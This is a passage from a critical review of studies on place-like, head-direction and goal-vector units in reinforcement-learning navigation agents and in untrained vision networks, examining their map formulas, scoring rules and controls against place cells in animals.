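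These labels describe only the shape of a route, so a route can count as direct even if the agent did not know where the goal was. In one version of the box, all four walls had the same colour and there was no poster, so an agent could only try the corners one after another. The classifier labelled about 25 per cent of these episodes direct because the agent tried the right corner first by chance. In another version, the colours left two corners indistinguishable, and about half of the episodes counted as direct. The share of direct routes, which Liu and Borisyuk compare with the tuning of the agents' units, therefore includes lucky guesses.

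With the poster on the north wall, agents mostly circled early in training and later shifted towards direct routes and corner testing. Mice and humans in water mazes also move from non-spatial to spatial strategies, but they circle much less and learn far faster. Liu and Borisyuk compared animal and human data from the first and second-to-last trials with agents at 80,000 and 1.6 million steps. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the agents had completed at least 400 episodes by the first point and 8,000 by the second.

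### Activity maps and the spatial score

Liu and Borisyuk recorded the first layer of the policy branch, which they chose because its maps looked the most compelling. Each agent made 216 journeys, 100 from random starting points and 116 from points along the walls. They then laid a grid of 30 by 30 points over the box and calculated a value for each unit at each grid point i:

a_i = (1/N) Σ z_j exp(−d_ij / 20)

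The sum runs over all N recorded time steps, z_j is the unit's activity at step j, and d_ij is the distance between the grid point and the agent's position at that step. A step taken at the grid point has a weight of 1, compared with 0.37 for a step 20 units away and 0.05 for a step 60 units away. Finally, they subtracted the map's average, so positive values mean above-average activity.

To score a map, they took every pair of above-average points, multiplied the two values together, and gave the product more weight the closer the points were. They did the same for the below-average points, added the two totals, and divided by the sum of all the squared map values:

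S = (S₊ + S₋) / Σ ã_i², where S₊ = Σ exp(−d_ij / 50) ã_i ã_j

In the formula for S₊, ã_i and ã_j are the map values, after the subtraction, at two above-average points, and d_ij is now the distance between those points. S₋ is the same sum for below-average points.

The score is high when active points lie together and inactive points lie together, even if the map has nothing like a place field. By this formula, a unit that is uniformly active in the western half of the box and silent in the eastern half scores roughly three times as high as a unit with a single compact 60-by-60 field in a corner. A high average score therefore shows that activity varies smoothly across the box, but not that it concentrates in one region, which is the first of the seven tests. Liu and Borisyuk do not report a comparison with shuffled data.

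### The missing correction for time spent

The paper describes a_i as a weighted average, but the printed formula divides by N, the total number of steps, instead of the sum of the weights. It therefore does not correct for the time the agent spends in each place.

Suppose a unit's activity is always 1, so it carries no information, and the agent spends 80 of 100 steps near one corner and 20 near another. At the first corner, the 80 nearby steps each have a weight close to 1 and the 20 distant steps each have a weight close to 0. The printed formula gives 80/100 = 0.8 there and 20/100 = 0.2 at the second corner, so the unit appears to prefer the first. Dividing by the summed weights instead gives 80/80 = 1 and 20/20 = 1, a flat map. The second row of the table shows a unit that is twice as active at the second corner, but the printed formula puts its peak at the first.

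| Activity near the first and second corner | Map values by the printed formula | Map values corrected for time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1 and 2 |

The printed formula multiplies the corrected map by a map of where the agent spent its time. The resulting distortion is worst for units whose average activity is far from zero, and milder for units whose activity varies evenly around zero.

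The published maps may or may not contain this error. Liu and Borisyuk (2024) printed the same equation in the version of the study published under the same title in *Neural Networks*. That article offers the data on request but doesn't link to the code, which may have divided by the right quantity even though the equation does not. The maps don't settle the question. Liu and Borisyuk observe that the maps clearly depend on the agents' routes, and that the loop is visible in some maps from agents that circled. An uncorrected map would show such a loop even for a unit with constant activity, but a corrected map could also show one if the unit responded to what the agent saw along the way.

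If the maps are uncorrected, the goal corner and the walls are among the places most likely to stand out, because every successful journey ends in that corner and more than half of the journeys start beside a wall. Agents that get stuck would distort the maps most, because a stuck episode contributes 200 steps from almost the same spot, while an agent can cross the box in 30.

### Training agents to name their quadrant

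Some agents also had an auxiliary task. Most of these tasks required the network to predict something extra at every step, and training used the correct answers from the simulator to adjust the network's connections and reduce its errors. Some predictions were numbers, such as the distance to the platform or the angle between the agent's heading and east. Others were categories: which wall the agent was facing, which quadrant of the box it was in, or whether turning left or right would make it face a given direction sooner. Two other tasks added small rewards instead, one for being near the platform and one for visiting new parts of the box.

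Agents asked category questions had higher spatial scores than agents without an extra task, whose maps were among the least coherent. The quadrant question raised the scores most. Category questions slowed learning at first but led to better navigation by the end of training. When agents had to name both their quadrant and the wall they faced, their location and direction scores were about as high as the best from either question alone. Their navigation was slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

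The result for quadrants is not very surprising. Liu and Borisyuk recorded units in the policy branch, which also produces the quadrant answers, and only one layer separates those units from the answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore trains the units directly to encode position. An animal in a pool gets no quadrant information from a simulator, although Liu and Borisyuk suggest that animals might have some coarse internal information of this kind. The agents without an extra task are the fairer comparison with animals, and their maps were weaker.

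### Direction and location

Liu and Borisyuk also mapped each unit's activity by heading and calculated a direction score from the map. They treated each heading with above-average activity as an arrow whose length was the unit's activity there, and averaged the arrows. They did the same for headings with below-average activity, then took the mean of the two averaged arrows' lengths as the score. A unit active for one narrow range of headings scores high. Such a unit resembles a head-direction cell, a type of neuron in several regions of the rodent brain that fires when the animal faces a particular direction.

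Late in training, agents with higher direction scores used direct routes more often. Agents with higher spatial scores did too, but the correlation was weaker. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that when the platform is always in the south-east, knowing which way is south-east may matter more than knowing where you are. They add that spatial scores might have the stronger correlation in another task, and that the result may depend on how they defined the two scores.

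The correlation between direction scores and direct routes could also come from the printed method, without any unit being tuned to direction. The direction maps use the same equations as the location maps, so as printed they do not correct for the time the agent spends facing each way. An agent that usually swims straight to the south-east corner spends most of its time facing between south and east, so a unit with constant activity would appear tuned to the south-east. In an agent that circles, such a unit would appear to have little or no preference. Corrected maps would show how much of the correlation remains.

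Heading and location are also hard to separate when an agent repeats the same routes. If it always passes through the north-west of the box facing south-east, a unit tuned to that heading will look as if it is tuned to the north-west. Skaggs and colleagues addressed this problem in a rat by calculating how much information direction added to location, but Liu and Borisyuk scored location and direction separately.

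### A maze with a shortcut

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) used a corrected map formula that divides by the summed weights. The agents again moved in a 300 by 300 box with an invisible goal in one corner, this time the top right. A long wall separated a corridor along the top from the rest of the box. Agents could always enter the corridor by a longer route, and in some episodes a pink section of the wall was open as a shortcut. Every other wall was white, so opening the shortcut also removed the only landmark. Each agent trained with a fixed probability of finding the shortcut open.

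These networks had 64 units in each layer, and Liu and Borisyuk recorded the recurrent layer. At 36 points in training, they tested every agent from the same 50 starting positions and headings, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed. They rescaled every map to the same overall variance, then measured how much it varied within windows of 5 by 5 grid points, and treated smoother maps as stronger spatial coding. Like the earlier score, this one measures coherence and does not require a place field. Because of the rescaling, a unit whose activity hardly changed across the maze could score as well as one that switched fully on and off.

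The maps became smoother early in training, while the agents were learning the longer route, and then changed little. The agents' use of the shortcut kept improving long afterwards. Agents that had found it open in only 10 per cent of training episodes eventually took it about half the time it was available, and those that had found it open in at least 30 per cent took it almost every time. In the water-maze agents, too, location and direction scores changed little after about the first million of their 3 million training steps.

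Liu and Borisyuk conclude that consistent spatial activity is necessary for basic navigation but not sufficient for advanced strategies. The timing supports the claim about advanced strategies, since agents with stable maps still missed the shortcut. It doesn't establish that basic navigation requires consistent spatial activity, because routes also become more regular as an agent learns, which could make the maps smoother by itself. Nobody disrupted the spatial activity to see whether basic navigation failed.

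To find common patterns, Liu and Borisyuk sorted the maps from all agents and all stages of training into 12 clusters. The clusters formed mirror-image pairs. For each group of units that was more active than average in some region, a group of roughly equal size was less active there. Place cells, by contrast, fire mainly inside their fields. A later layer of an artificial network can use a drop in activity just as easily as a rise.

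Some clusters highlighted the goal corner. The one with the clearest peak there was the most common early on and then declined, while maps that highlighted the entrance to the longer route became more common. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the goal's exact position matters most while the agent is first learning what the goal is, and that the route matters more later. But a value signal might change in much the same way, because an agent first learns to predict reward right beside the goal, and the prediction then spreads back along the corridor towards the entrance. This is a serious possibility because the recorded layer also feeds the value branch.

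### The planned route

The follow-up's most interesting result concerns all 64 units together. Liu and Borisyuk treated the layer's activity at each step as a point in a 64-dimensional space. They divided the points from before the agent entered the corridor into two sets, according to whether the agent then took the longer route or the shortcut. To measure how far apart the two sets were, they paired points across them so that the total distance was as small as possible, then divided the average distance within pairs by the largest distance between any two points.

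The two sets moved apart during training, and the separation grew as the agent used the shortcut more. Both sets covered similar parts of the maze, so they would have overlapped heavily if activity depended only on the agent's position. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the network encodes the planned route rather than the agent's present location, and that it does so across the population rather than in single units.

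The pink wall could explain the separation more simply, because the agent can see it only when the shortcut is closed. A skilled agent takes the shortcut when it is open and the longer route when it is closed, so the two sets will contain different views. Liu and Borisyuk therefore repeated the analysis using only episodes with the shortcut open, and the separation still increased with skill. They also recorded the actions of one agent that used the shortcut about 60 per cent of the time and made every other agent repeat them. The separation still increased during training, even though every network received identical views.

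The replay rules out better routes alone as the cause of the increase. But it also weakens the case for a plan, because an agent moved along another agent's route isn't carrying out its own plan. Its network can distinguish the two routes only from its current view and its memory of earlier views. Even at the same spot, an agent bound for the shortcut probably faces a different way from one bound for the longer entrance. The result shows that networks become better at telling the routes apart before they diverge completely. Comparing steps with the same position, heading and view would be a stricter test for a plan.

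The contrast between the population and single units is also less sharp than it sounds. Liu and Borisyuk do not report how well each unit alone distinguished the routes, but they found that units sensitive to the pink wall contributed more than other units to the separation between routes, even when the wall was open and no pink was visible. Some place cells also fire differently depending on whether the animal is heading for the goal, so sensitivity to the route would not make these units less like place cells.

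### Tests that neither study ran

Neither study moved the goal, so their results don't show whether a unit active in the goal corner responds to the corner, the goal or the expected reward. Moving the platform after training would reveal little, because the agent could detect the move only by reaching the old corner and finding that the episode did not end. A more informative test would be to continue training with the platform in the centre of the box, or to vary its position throughout training, as in the ring-shaped pool.

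Liu and Borisyuk also didn't silence any units. They list this as future work in the follow-up, and it would take little compute in the water-maze agents, whose recorded layer has only 16 units. Without such a test, the correlations between tuning and good navigation don't show that the agents use the tuned units.

Each of the seven versions of the water maze had its own agents, and no agent moved to a new environment, so there was no opportunity to observe remapping. The closest comparison is between maps with the shortcut open and closed. Some units' maps changed clearly, and more so in agents that used the shortcut well, but these agents had experienced both conditions throughout training.

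Trained and untrained networks are hard to compare because untrained agents barely move and their maps cover different areas from those of trained agents. Replaying the same recorded routes through both networks could solve this, since any difference between the maps would then come from training. Liu and Borisyuk used replay only to measure the separation between routes, and they warn that controlling what an agent sees can weaken its representations or hide some entirely.

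## Image-based agents that approach hidden or visible goals

The water-maze agents all had a hidden goal and moved by turning and stepping forward. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric*, varied both conditions and found that each affects whether place-like units appear. They also tested whether disturbing the units impaired navigation.

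### Two tasks and two sets of actions

In the first task, called guidance, the goal is an unmarked spot that never moves. The room is a square 2.75 metres across, with distinct colours on the walls to serve as landmarks. In the second task, aiming, a red cylinder marks the goal, and both move to a new random spot every 10 trials. In both tasks, the agent gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and a trial lasts at most 100 steps. Each agent trained for 4,000 trials.

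The agent receives a colour image 48 pixels wide and 12 high. The image covers 240 degrees, so half of what the agent saw is still in view after it turns around. Three convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the image, feed a layer of 50 units. From this layer, the network estimates the value of each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network has no memory.

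The agent moves between the points of a hexagonal grid, where each point has six neighbours. With compass-based actions, it can step to any neighbour, whichever way it is facing, or turn to face any of the six directions. With body-based actions, it can only step forward or turn 60 degrees to the left or right.

Some agents had both sets of actions, and they came to use mostly compass-based actions in guidance and mostly body-based ones in aiming. The preference in guidance may arise only because compass-based actions let an agent step in any direction without turning first. But they save just as much turning in aiming, so something else must explain the preference there. Body-based actions are probably easier to learn when the goal is visible. "Turn towards the red object" works anywhere in the room, whereas to choose a compass direction the agent must also work out its heading from the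 walls.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng then trained separate agents on each combination of task and action set.

| Task and actions | Learning | Units in the 50-unit layer | Performance from new starts or with new goal positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, compass-based | Slightly better final reward | Place-like units | Better of the two |
| Guidance, body-based | Similar speed | No place-like units | Worse, especially in large rooms |
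| Aiming, compass-based | Slower | Few place-like units, some vector units | Worse, and falls sharply without landmarks |
| Aiming, body-based | Faster | Mostly vector units | Better of the two |

### The rule for calling a unit a place cell

They mapped the units on the same 25 by 25 grid and six headings that Diekmann and colleagues later used. They defined a unit's field as the area where its activity was at least 15 per cent of its peak. A unit counted as a place cell if its field covered less than half the arena and the field's centre stayed within 5 per cent of the arena's size across all six headings. In the standard room, 5 per cent is about 14 centimetres, only slightly more than the 11 centimetres between grid points.

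This rule is strict about heading but allows large fields. It excludes units whose activity slopes gently across the whole room, which could score highly under Liu and Borisyuk's method, but a unit active throughout 45 per cent of the room could still pass. If the goal is near the middle of the room, "step north" is the best action across a large region to the south of it. A unit that represents the best action could therefore be classified as a place cell, even though its field would change if the agent learned a new goal.

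The rule also defines egocentric vector units, whose fields stay at a fixed distance and direction from the agent. For aiming, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng made a second set of maps by keeping the agent at the centre of the room and moving the red cylinder over the grid. Many units responded when the cylinder was at a particular distance from the agent and angle to its heading, so they are goal-vector units in this narrow sense. But the cylinder's position in the image gives its direction and its apparent size gives its distance, so such a unit may only detect a red patch of a certain size in a certain part of the image. By contrast, many goal-direction cells in bats do not need a visible goal.

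### Fields near the hidden goal

In guidance, the fields of the place-like units together covered the whole room but tended to gather around the goal. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng measured how evenly the activity covered the room by adding up the maps of all the place-like units and calculating the entropy of the total:

H = −Σ q_i log2 q_i

Here q_i is the share of the total activity at grid point i. Entropy is highest when all 625 points have the same share, which gives log2 625 = 9.288. The agents' value was 9.035, so by this measure the activity was only slightly uneven. Activity spread evenly over about 525 points and absent from the rest would have the same entropy, since 2 to the power of 9.035 is about 525.

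The entropy may understate how much the fields cluster near the goal, because it is calculated from whole fields and not just their centres. If many fields are centred near the goal but each covers a third of the room, their sum will still be fairly even. Entropy also does not show where the activity is concentrated. The evidence that it is concentrated near the goal comes from the plot of field centres.

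Vijayabaskaran and Cheng compare this with how place fields gather at goals in animals, but the agents' frequent visits to the goal could also explain it. A value signal could too, and it would pass the rule for place cells if it was active only near the goal. Varying the goal's position, the control used in the ring-shaped pool, would not work well for an agent without memory. Letting the agent learn a second fixed goal and seeing which fields stay in place would be more informative.

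### Why the actions matter

The agents with body-based actions found the hidden goal without any place-like units in the layer that Vijayabaskaran and Cheng examined, so the task does not require such units in that layer. These agents had a slightly lower final reward, but they may not have navigated worse, because turns also reduced their reward.

The difference in their units probably comes from what the 50-unit layer has to help calculate. The table shows the fewest actions an agent needs to reach a goal one step to the north.

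| Agent's heading relative to north | Compass-based actions | Body-based actions |
|---|---|---|
| Facing north | 1 | 1 |
| 60 degrees away | 1 | 2 |
| 120 degrees away | 1 | 3 |
| Facing south | 1 | 4 |

With compass-based actions, the best action and its value depend on the agent's location but not its heading. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng point out that place-like units in the layer just before the output are a simple way to calculate such values. With body-based actions, the best action and its value also change with heading, so that layer has to carry heading information too, and a unit that responded the same way at every heading would be less useful.

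The result is also relevant to whether place-like units might appear in a network that has not learned to navigate. The agents with body-based actions had the same kind of images and the same layers before the output, but they did not have place-like units after training, so the images and layers alone were not enough to produce them. In the agents that did develop place-like units, the units appeared slowly, and took longer than the vector units in aiming. Counting place-like units in the untrained networks would show how much learning added.

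However, part of what looks like a cognitive map comes from the designers' choice of actions. When the agent selects "step north", the simulator moves it north, so the network never has to work out whether north is ahead or behind. An animal must combine the decision to go north with its own heading before it can move. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng acknowledge that their model leaves out this conversion and suggest that a separate system could do it. They also point out that body-based decisions need converting, because "turn left" requires different muscles on a bicycle and on foot. But that conversion does not require knowing which way is north.

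The agent's images change when it turns, but its place-like units respond in the same way to the different images from one spot. Reward encourages this because the actions are compass-based, so the best action at a given spot is the same whichever way the agent faces. The experiment therefore shows that learning can combine views into a representation of location when heading is irrelevant to the choice of action, but not that it would do so in an agent that moves relative to its own heading, as an animal does.

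Vijayabaskaran and Cheng predict that, where stable landmarks are available, animals that mainly use an allocentric strategy will develop more place cells than animals that mainly use an egocentric one. They propose that animals acquire such representations during development or evolution and then adjust them to each task, rather than building them anew, since mammals learn these tasks far faster than the agents do.

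### Better performance from new starting points

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng trained agents on 80 per cent of the possible starting locations and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent to see whether they had learned more than memorised routes. In the guidance task, agents with compass-based actions succeeded more often from the new starts than the other group in all three rooms, which were 2.75, 4 and 5.5 metres across. This gap grew with room size, although room size had little effect on learning. Most of the difference between the two groups did not appear in their learning curves.

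In aiming, the advantage shifted to the agents with body-based actions. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng held back 20 per cent of the goal positions for testing, then removed first the walls and later the point lights, leaving the agent with fewer landmarks each time. With each removal, the agents with compass-based actions learned less and did worse at the held-back positions. The agents with body-based actions learned equally well throughout and did better at the held-back positions when there were fewer landmarks, perhaps because the cylinder was then easier to pick out.

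Place-like units thus accompanied better generalization in guidance, but this doesn't show that they caused it. The action set also changed, and compass-based actions make the task simpler. An agent with body-based actions has to learn what to do for each of six headings at every location, whereas the right compass direction is the same for all six. The new locations were new only as starting points, so an agent may have passed through them during training. An agent with body-based actions would mostly have done so while already facing the goal.

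A second line of evidence comes from dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of units at a time so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. In the guidance task, the number of place-like units rose with the share switched off and was highest at 50 per cent, above which learning became unstable. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng take this as a sign that place-like units belong to more general solutions. But dropout also encourages redundancy, because a network that may lose any unit works better if several units do the same job. The number of place-like units could therefore rise even if the agent's solution stayed the same.

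A later review from the same group, *A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals* (Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), narrows the claim further. It notes that the 2022 tests never moved or rotated the landmarks. It adds that such an agent stores a preferred action for each location and has no separate representation of the goal, so it can reach only one goal at a time and has to relearn for another. The review uses "guidance" only for navigation that carries over to new goal locations, so by its definition the 2022 agents had not learned guidance.

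### Adding noise to the units

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng next added random noise to the units of trained agents and counted how often the agents still found the goal. They disturbed either one unit or all the units of one type, scaling the noise to the highest activity in the layer. In guidance with compass-based actions, disturbing place-like units impaired performance the most, whether singly or as a group. In aiming, disturbing any single unit severely impaired performance, and vector units were no more important than the others.

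The noise tests show that the agents' behaviour depends on the place-like units. The comparison between whole groups is harder to interpret, since Vijayabaskaran and Cheng do not describe matching the groups for size, and disturbing more units adds more noise. The test on single units avoids this problem. But adding noise to a unit differs from silencing it. A place-like unit is normally inactive in most of the room, so noise produces false activity in places where the rest of the network was trained with that unit inactive. The same amount of noise would have less effect on a unit that is active almost everywhere.

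The test also can't show what the important units represent. If the place-like units near the goal encoded expected reward rather than location, disturbing them would still harm navigation.

### Images combined with a vector to the goal

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026), in *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, gave a similar agent a goal vector in addition to images. At every step, the simulator supplied the distance to the goal, the goal's direction and the agent's heading, with both angles measured from the same fixed reference direction. This vector stands in for what an animal might calculate by keeping track of its own movements. The network processed the images and the vector in separate layers, then combined them in a layer of 50 units just before the output for 12 compass-based actions. The goal was again hidden and fixed.

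One group of agents trained with both signals always present. The other group trained with one signal or the other missing for 10 trials in every 30. After training, the second group could navigate almost perfectly with either signal alone. The first group found the goal in only about 56 per cent of tests with images alone and 39 per cent with the vector alone, and the difference between these figures was not statistically significant. Both groups did well with both signals. The first group was therefore combining the signals, even though either one would have been enough.

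The noise during training determined whether an agent combined the signals or relied on one. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng used pose noise, which changed the position that a signal indicated, for instance by shifting the camera, and sensor noise, which disturbed the pixels or the first layer that processed the vector. When both signals were always present and one had strong pose noise, the agents learned to ignore the noisy signal, and with that signal alone they did no better than a network with random connections. Moderate sensor noise in the images raised success with images alone from 56 to 77 per cent, but it lowered success with the noise-free vector from 39 to 20 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance.

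The study used this behaviour to explain two puzzling animal results. In one, rats with damage to the vestibular system, which senses movement and balance, learned a water maze faster than undamaged rats when the starting position varied. In the other, mice with an impaired cerebellum took slightly more direct routes than normal mice in the light but failed to learn in the dark. Agents with no vector behaved like the rats, and agents with a very noisy vector behaved like the mice. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that an animal may do better without a poor signal than if it has to learn to combine it with a good one. They chose the amounts of noise to model each group of animals, so the match is only qualitative. However, the result for mice does not depend on one pair of settings, because Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2025) had found the same pattern with less noise in both groups in *Visual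 and Goal Vector Signals Interact to Shape Behavior and Spatial Representations*.

### Place-like units that follow the vector

Place-like units appeared in both groups of agents. When Vijayabaskaran and Cheng removed one signal, most of these units still counted as place-like, while others fell silent or lost their compact fields. Removing the vector eliminated more place-like units than removing the images did. In agents trained with missing signals, many units also kept their fields in the same location with only the vector, and fewer did with only the images. In agents always trained with both signals, almost all the fields moved when one was removed.

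Vijayabaskaran and Cheng compare this to rats, whose place cells largely keep their fields in the dark but lose them when the vestibular system is disrupted. They also caution that the vector gives the goal's relative position directly, while the network has to extract similar information from the images. Because the goal never moves, the vector also determines the agent's position. If the goal is one metre to the north, for example, the agent must be one metre south of that fixed location. Place-like units that depend on the vector are therefore no more surprising than place-like units in an agent that receives its own coordinates.

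These units are also goal-vector units. With the images removed, each unit's activity depends only on the vector and the agent's heading. If an experimenter moved the goal half a metre east and the simulator supplied the correct new vector, every field would have to move half a metre east too. A field that stays in one place while the goal is fixed can therefore be tied to a fixed distance and direction from the goal. The hippocampus also contains such cells, but they are a minority.

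In a similar experiment with conflicting signals, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng rotated the vector so that it pointed away from the goal. When the agents had only the vector, the centres of the fields rotated around the goal by almost exactly the same angle, and the agents increasingly missed the goal. When they also had the images, many fields rotated much less, some did not move, and the agents found the goal more often. The units whose fields stayed in place must have relied on the images. It is unknown whether these fields would also stay in place if the goal moved.

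The way fields moved when a signal disappeared is also a poor match for remapping between rooms, because no agent learned two different rooms. For agents that had always had both signals, losing one made half of the input to the shared layer unfamiliar, and that alone could have shifted the fields.

This study did control for the number of units when it disturbed each type, which strengthens the 2022 result. Place-like units again mattered most in both groups of agents. Agents with a larger share of them also took more direct routes, but noise during training could have lowered both the number of place-like units and the quality of navigation. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng conclude that place cells do not necessarily imply a cognitive map, because such activity emerges to meet a task's needs.

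### A preliminary report from a Rainbow agent

Both studies used variants of the deep Q-network. In the conference poster *Formation of cognitive maps in AI agents through reinforcement learning*, Kidachi and Kikuchi (2025) report similar units in an agent that searched for a goal using only images and was trained with Rainbow, another deep reinforcement-learning method. They had previously found place-like units in such an agent. In the poster, they report that the units' fields were larger in larger environments, as in animals, and that all three layers they examined contained units tuned to heading.

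The result is preliminary because the published abstract gives no counts of units or agents and no rule for identifying a place field. The match in field size also has a simple explanation that does not require a map. If a room doubles in every dimension, the view from its centre stays the same, and the agent has to walk twice as far before the view changes by the same amount. Any unit that responds to a particular view would then have a field twice as wide.

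## Place-like units in networks never trained to navigate

If a unit can look like a place cell just by responding to a particular view, its network need not have learned to navigate. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) searched for place-like units in networks that sort photographs by the objects they show. They found many, and also found them in networks with random connections. They concluded that place cells may be a by-product of any sufficiently complex system and may have no special role in navigation. The result is important for anyone who counts place-like units in an artificial agent, but the study does not provide the evidence needed for its conclusion about brains.

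### Photographs of a virtual laboratory

Luo and colleagues built a virtual three-dimensional laboratory and marked out a 17-by-17 grid of points in a square area of it. At each of the 289 points they took 24 first-person pictures, one every 15 degrees, for a total of 6,936. The viewer had no goal and earned no reward, and they took the same number of pictures at every point, so neither reward value nor time spent at a location can explain any place-like units they found.

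They fed the pictures one at a time to three well-known vision networks, none of which has a memory. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks. The third, a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them, with fewer built-in assumptions than the other two about which parts of an image belong together. They tested each network in two versions, one trained to recognise objects and one with random connection strengths.

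To identify place-like units, they averaged each unit's activity over all 24 headings and looked for fields that covered at least 10 "pixels" of the map and at most half of the area. They scored each unit for direction much as Liu and Borisyuk did. For borders, they compared activity near each wall with activity in the middle of the area.

The limits on field size come from a study of rats, *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population* (Tanni, de Cothi and Barry, 2022). To remove fields that arise from noise, the study also required each field to be stable, with a correlation of at least 0.25 between maps made from odd and even minutes. Luo and colleagues do not mention this requirement, but it would not have excluded any fields in their vision network, because a network without memory responds identically whenever it receives the same picture.

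Many units at every depth of the trained VGG-16 met the criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and most units met more than one. A significant share were tuned to both place and direction. The untrained networks also contained units of all three kinds. Luo and colleagues show the shares in pie charts without stating percentages, so the result is not suited to numerical comparison with animal recordings.

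### Reading position from the remaining units

Luo and colleagues then kept the vision networks fixed and trained decoders to estimate the viewer's coordinates, heading and distance to the nearest wall. Each decoder was linear, so its estimate was a weighted sum of the units' activity. In the main comparison, they fitted the decoders to pictures from 30 per cent of the locations (about 87) and tested them on pictures from the rest.

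Decoding errors are given as a share of the area's width. A decoder that always guessed the centre would be wrong by roughly 40 per cent of the width on average. Decoders for all three networks did substantially better than this, and better than random guesses, whether or not the network had been trained. The untrained VGG-16 also gave low errors, though higher than the trained one's.

To test whether the decoders depended on the place-like units, the team ranked those units by peak activity or number of fields, removed a growing share from the top, and fitted a new decoder to the remaining units. The error in location hardly rose, even after they removed a large share. Removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units the original decoder weighted most heavily raised the error more, but the remaining units still carried enough information to estimate position.

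This shows that information about position is spread widely through the networks. It is weaker evidence that place-like units are superfluous, partly because a single compact field is of little use in linear decoding, so the ranking removed units that the decoder may not have relied on much. If one unit's activity rises steadily from 0 at the west wall to 1 at the east wall, multiplying it by the width of the room gives the east–west coordinate exactly. A unit that is active only in the middle of the room is silent near both walls, so the decoder would need many such units, with fields in different places, to recover the same coordinate.

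Fitting a new decoder after each removal also means that the remaining units can compensate for the missing ones. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng instead added noise to the place-like units of trained agents and left the rest of the network unchanged, and the agents navigated worse.

### How random connections can produce a place field

The view changes gradually as a viewer moves, so anything calculated smoothly from the view also changes gradually with location. In many networks, a unit outputs zero when its summed input is negative. If that sum is positive in only one part of the room, the unit is active only there.

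An eight-metre corridor with a poster on each end wall is enough to show this. A poster looks 10 degrees wide from one metre away, 5 degrees from two metres, and so on. For simplicity, the viewer sees in all directions at once. Each unit in the table multiplies the two apparent widths by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero.

| Metres from the west wall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
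|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West poster (degrees) | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| East poster (degrees) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 |
| Unit A: 6 − west − east | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B: 8 − 2 × west − east | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit C: west − east − 1 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit A has a place field in the middle of the corridor, although neither poster is there and neither apparent width peaks there. Unit B's different weights move its field slightly east, and unit C looks like a border cell. These responses arise without any learning, but they depend on suitable constants. With a constant of 20, unit A would be active everywhere, and with a negative constant it would never be active, so only some random units will have a field.

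With an ordinary camera, the viewer would see one poster at a time. When the viewer faced west, unit A would be inactive beside the west wall and most active at the far end of the corridor, and this pattern would reverse when the viewer faced east. This is probably why the activity of so many units in the vision networks depended on heading as well as place.

A similar calculation may apply to the hippocampus. In notes for a talk, Mainali (2024) describes a CA1 neuron that adds up a large number of inputs and fires only when the total crosses a threshold. In the derivation, each input is a bell-shaped bump of activity with width σ, centred on some location. The totals at two places a distance Δx apart then have a correlation of

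exp(−Δx² / 4σ²)

If σ is 10 centimetres, the correlation is 0.78 for places 10 centimetres apart and 0.02 for places 40 centimetres apart. The total therefore varies smoothly across space, with peaks at random positions. Only the tops of these peaks exceed the threshold, and they form the place fields. Raising the threshold makes the fields fewer and smaller.

Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak (2025), in *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities*, report that this model matches the arrangement, shapes and sizes of place fields in bats and rodents, in one, two and three dimensions. They take this to suggest that the connections into CA1 are mostly random. That supports part of Luo and colleagues' claim, since a place field need not reflect careful wiring. However, the inputs in the derivation are already tuned to location, so the model explains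 how CA1 could turn one spatial code into another, but not where the spatial tuning came from.

*Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* reports place fields in simulated networks of randomly clustered neurons, without any learning specific to the environment. The fields' peak rates, sizes and spatial information resembled those recorded in rats on their first visit to a W-shaped track, though the distributions were not identical.

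### The step from vision networks to brains

The argument of Luo and colleagues can be set out in four steps:

1. Networks without any spatial training contain units that meet the usual criteria for place cells.
2. Position can still be decoded when those units are left out.
3. The brain is also a complex system that processes rich sensory input.
4. Place cells may therefore arise in the brain as a by-product, and may matter no more for navigation than other cells do.

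The finding about untrained networks applies almost directly to artificial agents. An agent that navigates by first-person images passes them through the same kind of layers, so some of its units may well have been place-like before training began.

Place-like units are not inevitable, since Vijayabaskaran and Cheng found none in their agents with body-based actions. Their result may differ from that of Luo and colleagues because they required a unit's field to stay in the same place at every heading, while Luo and colleagues averaged over headings. Units that respond to a place from certain angles seem to arise much more easily than units that respond to it from every angle.

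An untrained network provides a null hypothesis: what one would see if nothing specifically spatial were going on. To conclude that place cells in brains are nothing more than this, one has to show that they score no better than the network's units on the same measures. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* did not make that comparison. The three reviews that eLife published with it press this point in several ways, and the editors' summary calls the findings important but the evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

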